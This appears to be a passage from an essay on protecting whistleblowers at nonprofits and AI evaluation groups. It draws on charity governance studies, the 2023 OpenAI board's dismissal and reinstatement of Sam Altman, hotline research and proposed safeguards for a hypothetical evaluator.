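A nonprofit's board can dismiss its chief executive, so it is the only internal recipient of whistleblower reports with real power over that person. Directors are less likely to use that power if the chief executive pays them, does business with them or is related to them.

*Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2017) examines how governance relates to the diversion of charitable assets, meaning theft or other unauthorised use. American charities must disclose significant diversions on Form 990, and The Washington Post had compiled the disclosures. The study used 764 disclosures from 2008 to 2012, covering 682 charities, and matched each with a charity of similar size, in the same field and year, that had reported no diversion. It compared the two groups on 11 governance arrangements, nearly all yes-or-no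 items from the same form.

Charities with a higher proportion of independent directors were less likely to report a diversion, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for conflict-of-interest policies and family or business ties among the leaders. When all 11 arrangements were analysed together, charities with an outside audit were about 35% less likely to report a diversion, as were those that managed themselves instead of contracting management out. Charities with government grants were about 38% less likely to report one, as were those with public debt. A whistleblower policy was associated with fewer diversions when tested alone, but the link was not statistically significant in the full analysis.

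These are correlations, as Harris and colleagues acknowledge. Careful managers may both order audits and hire honest people. Charities disclose only the diversions they detect, so good governance could look less effective than it is if it also improves detection. The sample covered charities in general and predates most AI evaluators, and the researchers did not measure retaliation.

Form 990 also defines independence narrowly, in terms of pay, business dealings and family, so a director's old friend or former housemate can count as independent. In a field where colleagues, funders and friends overlap as much as they did around Nonlinear, a board could pass this test and still hesitate to believe a junior researcher over its chief executive.

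### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Altman's executives complained about him to the three outside members, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

Toner has testified that one starting point was when Sutskever came to confide his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that the independent directors then asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One section alleged "subtle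 retaliation" after Murati gave feedback.

In her own account in 2024, Toner said two executives had described "psychological abuse" and sent documentation (Tong, *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*). She also accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and "in some cases outright lying" (Fortune, 2024), and said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

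Altman rejects this description. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court in May 2026. In 2024 he conceded that he could have handled a dispute with a former director, who he believed was harming OpenAI, "with more grace and care", according to Maginative's *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review*.

Sutskever took precautions that suggest he feared Altman's reaction. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He left Altman off the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make his discussions with the directors "disappear", and he sent it by a self-deleting email because he feared leaks. Toner said other employees were afraid too, because they had seen Altman retaliate against people, according to Transformer's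 *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. No court or regulator has found that Altman retaliated against anyone.

The directors' positions were not secure either, and a chief executive can weaken the people who would receive a complaint without knowing about it. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and that at one point he supported doing so.

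On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in him. Brockman resigned. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, backed Altman and announced that it had hired both men. Nearly all of OpenAI's 800 or so employees signed a letter calling for the directors to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America. Altman was chief executive again four days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever had signed the staff letter, and later said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

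Toner attributes much of the staff's support for Altman to fear of him. Many of the signatures have simpler explanations. Employees held shares, the board had explained little to them, and they could see the company collapsing. According to The Free Press Journal, Murati criticised Altman's leadership but said she backed his return because she feared instability without him.

### What the law firm and the witnesses added

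In December 2023 OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read thousands of documents, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to Tong and Tiwary (2024), the firm found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or finances. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary, the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

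According to the summary, the directors were entitled to dismiss a chief executive they no longer trusted, but Altman's conduct did not oblige them to. The summary does not address retaliation, and OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers accepted the executives' account. Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI announced new directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

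The trial of Musk's lawsuit put the main participants under oath. Toner said there was "no one single cause", and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo. In recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony is the most important addition because she had played down her role after the New York Times first reported her concerns. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it made no finding about Altman's honesty.

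Murati's and Sutskever's accounts support each other less than they seem to, because he relied on her for much of his evidence. He admitted that he had not checked her information with other people the memo named. He said this "didn't occur to me", and he now thinks secondhand knowledge should prompt further investigation. However, he had little to gain by confirming the memo, because he still has a financial interest in OpenAI and believes it is probably paying his legal fees.

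The independent directors made the complaint possible, because Sutskever would not have written the memo for a board he considered friendly to Altman. They failed at the next stage, when they could have put Altman on paid leave and hired an outside investigator. That would have given them findings to show staff. Employees and Microsoft might still have revolted, but the directors could have explained themselves better.

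### Who receives the complaint

If a board names one director to receive complaints about the chief executive, whistleblowers don't have to guess which director is safe to approach. Many organisations seem not to do this. The Institute of Internal Auditors surveyed organisations with hotlines and found that an audit committee helped to oversee the hotline at 36% of them. The chief executive and the full board each did so at 14%.

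A director named to receive complaints may be a friend of the accused or may leave the board. Three of the four OpenAI directors involved in the complaint were off the board within a week of acting on it. A small nonprofit could name a second recipient outside the board, such as its audit firm, so that staff still have someone to report to if the director is replaced.

An outside hotline lets a reporter stay anonymous while the organisation asks follow-up questions. The best evidence for hotlines comes from companies. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used a hotline provider's data on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

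In an earlier version of the research, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch compared firms that differed by one standard deviation, a moderately large gap, in how actively staff used their firm's internal reporting system. The more active firms had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years, paid 20.4% less in settlements and had no more complaints to regulators. The researchers concluded that a high number of reports usually means that managers hear about problems early, and does not by itself mean that a firm has more problems.

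This too is a correlation, and it comes from large companies, not AI organisations. Managers who encourage reports may also avoid lawsuits in other ways. Stubben and Welch found that firms with weaker governance used their hotlines less, so part of the difference may come from governance. There is a little evidence from nonprofits as well. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier study of 128 frauds at charities, in which losses were smaller where there was an anonymous hotline.

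None of these studies shows that reporters escaped punishment. AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures suggesting that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. This may make internal reporting look riskier than it is, because about 75% of people whose tips led to successful SEC cases had also reported internally first, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know about.

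Even in an organisation large enough for a whistleblower to stay anonymous, a hotline is independent only if the person who reads the messages is. Transformer pointed out in late 2025 that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the whistleblower.

### Who investigates

Investigators have less reason to protect the accused if the accused did not hire them. But someone still has to choose the firm, pay it, set its questions and decide what to publish, and each of these steps can weaken the inquiry. Leverage Research investigated itself, and the Alan Turing Institute's chair did not name the third party that cleared the institute.

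OpenAI did better than either. Two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw WilmerHale's review while Altman was off the board. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation. But Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman, and a finding that he should have stayed dismissed would have reopened the crisis. The board also controlled what the public saw.

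There is no good statistical evidence on whether outside investigators reduce retaliation, but an organisation could make an inquiry more credible by agreeing its terms before anyone complains. The terms could give one independent director the power to start an inquiry, require the investigator to ask whether anyone has punished the whistleblower, and let the investigator write the public summary.

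### Funders and host charities

If an evaluator has several funders, a whistleblower's report that upsets one of them is less likely to force the evaluator to close. Colleagues then have less reason to resent the whistleblower, and they are less likely to believe a director who tries to keep them quiet by saying the organisation won't survive.

Harris and colleagues found that charities with more types of income (donations, government grants and earned fees) were more likely to report an asset diversion, probably because their accounts are harder to control. After the researchers controlled for the number of income types, charities with restricted gifts or government grants were less likely to report one. If both patterns hold for AI groups, an evaluator would do best to have several grants of the same kind from funders who check how it spends them.

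Several funders may behave like one if they take advice from the same people or if each assumes that another is watching. One very large backer can also overpower a board, as OpenAI's directors discovered. Microsoft did not control the nonprofit, but it could offer jobs to Altman, Brockman and the staff, so the board's power to dismiss Altman was much weaker than it had looked.

Hosting can protect staff of very small projects. When a larger charity employs them, the project's leader cannot dismiss anyone alone, and the host may have a personnel department, a hotline and directors who have never met the leader. But the host usually takes a percentage of the project's income, which the leader could threaten to move to another host. At 8%, a project with an income of $6 million would pay its host $480,000 a year. The host's distance from the project is also a drawback. Harris and colleagues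 found more asset diversions at charities that contracted out their management, though hosting is not quite the same thing.

Research on donor-funded organisations is mostly qualitative. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, based its study of reporting systems in development aid on case studies and 15 interviews with managers, whistleblowers, investigators and other experts. All the interviewees agreed to be named, so the study probably missed people who still feared an employer.

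### Published counts of reports and outcomes

Staff can judge a reporting system better if they know how many people used it and what happened to them, and funders can use the same figures to ask questions. According to AIWI, Anthropic has informally shared some figures on the use of its system in a review with METR. Stubben and Welch's evidence suggests that a funder should worry more about a large organisation that receives no reports than about one that receives many.

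Report counts reveal very little about a small organisation. NAVEX (2025), which sells hotline services, put the median at 1.57 reports per 100 employees in both 2023 and 2024. At that rate, a 30-person evaluator would receive about one report every two years. The next edition, NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report*, counted 2.37 million reports from organisations with about 77 million employees. That average is about twice the earlier median, but it still implies less than one report a year for the evaluator. Publishing "one report, not upheld" would tell outsiders almost nothing and might embarrass the person who made the report.

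Ten evaluators of that size could instead publish joint figures. At the median rate, they would expect about five reports a year between them, enough to show over several years whether people who report tend to leave. Someone would still have to check the figures. Only 39% of hotline programmes undergo formal audits, according to the trade publication Compliance Chief 360, which summarised a survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners.

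### Objections

Cost is a serious objection for a group of five people, but much less so for a group of 30. Naming a director costs nothing, and a hotline at $5,000 a year would take less than 0.1% of a $6 million income. An outside investigation that uses a hundred hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour would cost $50,000, or almost 1% of that income, and a five-person group might be unable to pay it. Funders could cover the cost, or several small groups could share an investigator, but managers would still spend weeks answering questions.

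Some reports are false, and a few are malicious. Someone who expects to lose their job for poor work may also make a report to gain protection. NAVEX found that privately owned companies in North America substantiated 49% of reports, compared with 42% at listed companies. Unsubstantiated reports are not necessarily false, since many lack enough evidence, but organisations will spend a lot of time on them. They can discipline people who knowingly lie, and they can keep dated records of poor performance so that a late report does not block a dismissal that was already under way.

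Fairness to the accused is hard to reconcile with protecting the reporter. OpenAI's directors gave Altman no chance to answer the memo before they dismissed him, which hurt them when they could not defend their decision. An accused person should hear the allegation and respond before the board decides, but in a small group, describing the allegation can reveal who made it. No procedure removes this conflict, but the board can delay telling the accused until the investigator has copied the evidence, and can then take decisions about the reporter's job away from the accused.

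Good evidence supports the objection that nonprofits adopt policies only to tick a box. Harris and colleagues could not tell whether the charities in their sample followed the arrangements they declared, and the whistleblower policy was one of the weaker predictors. In the survey by the IIA and the fraud examiners, 55% of respondents had an official process for complaints of retaliation, but only 44% trained managers to recognise and avoid it. Terracol (2025), who leads work on whistleblower protection at the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, writes that even the best policies can fail if nobody trusts them enough to use them. An organisation can check whether its policy works by asking staff anonymously whom they would tell about a concern involving the chief executive, and by sending a test message through the hotline.

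Training and policies cannot remove every reason employees stay silent. IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research, notes that employees may also stay silent for moral reasons. Staff at a safety nonprofit may feel that reporting wrongdoing would harm a cause they believe in.

### Three changes at the invented evaluator

The most useful change would be to require written approval from one board member, with no close ties to the chief executive, before anyone could dismiss or reassign a whistleblower, or let their contract lapse, within a year of the report. When the evaluator's director cited the budget six weeks after the researcher's report, this board member would have read the budget before approving any decision. The rule would help equally with the misspent grant and the softened test result, because it does not depend on keeping the researcher's name secret.

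The second change is to have the evaluator choose an outside investigator in advance and the AI company approve the choice in its access agreement. This matters most for the softened result, because investigating it requires an outside expert with access to the company's confidential logs. The company has much less reason to refuse that access when it signs the contract than after someone has complained. For the misspent grant, the evaluator's ordinary auditor could probably trace the spending.

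As a third change, the foundation that provides 60% of the evaluator's income could promise in its grant agreement to keep paying for six months while an inquiry runs, and keep a right to inspect the accounts. The promise would guarantee the evaluator $1.8 million and give colleagues less reason to fear a report about the grant. It would also help with the softened result, because the evaluator could survive for a while if the AI company ended its contract. Spreading the funding would be better in the long run, but the evaluator would have to find $1.8 million a year elsewhere to reduce the foundation's share to 30%, which could take years.

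The use of the grant might also come to light without the researcher reporting it. The IRS requires charities to disclose on Form 990 a diversion of assets above $250,000, or above 5% of gross receipts, which here would be $300,000. The missing $400,000 exceeds both thresholds, but it is debatable whether money that went to another of the evaluator's own projects counts as a diversion. The director may be the one who answers that question, though a board that reads the form before filing can ask about the answer.
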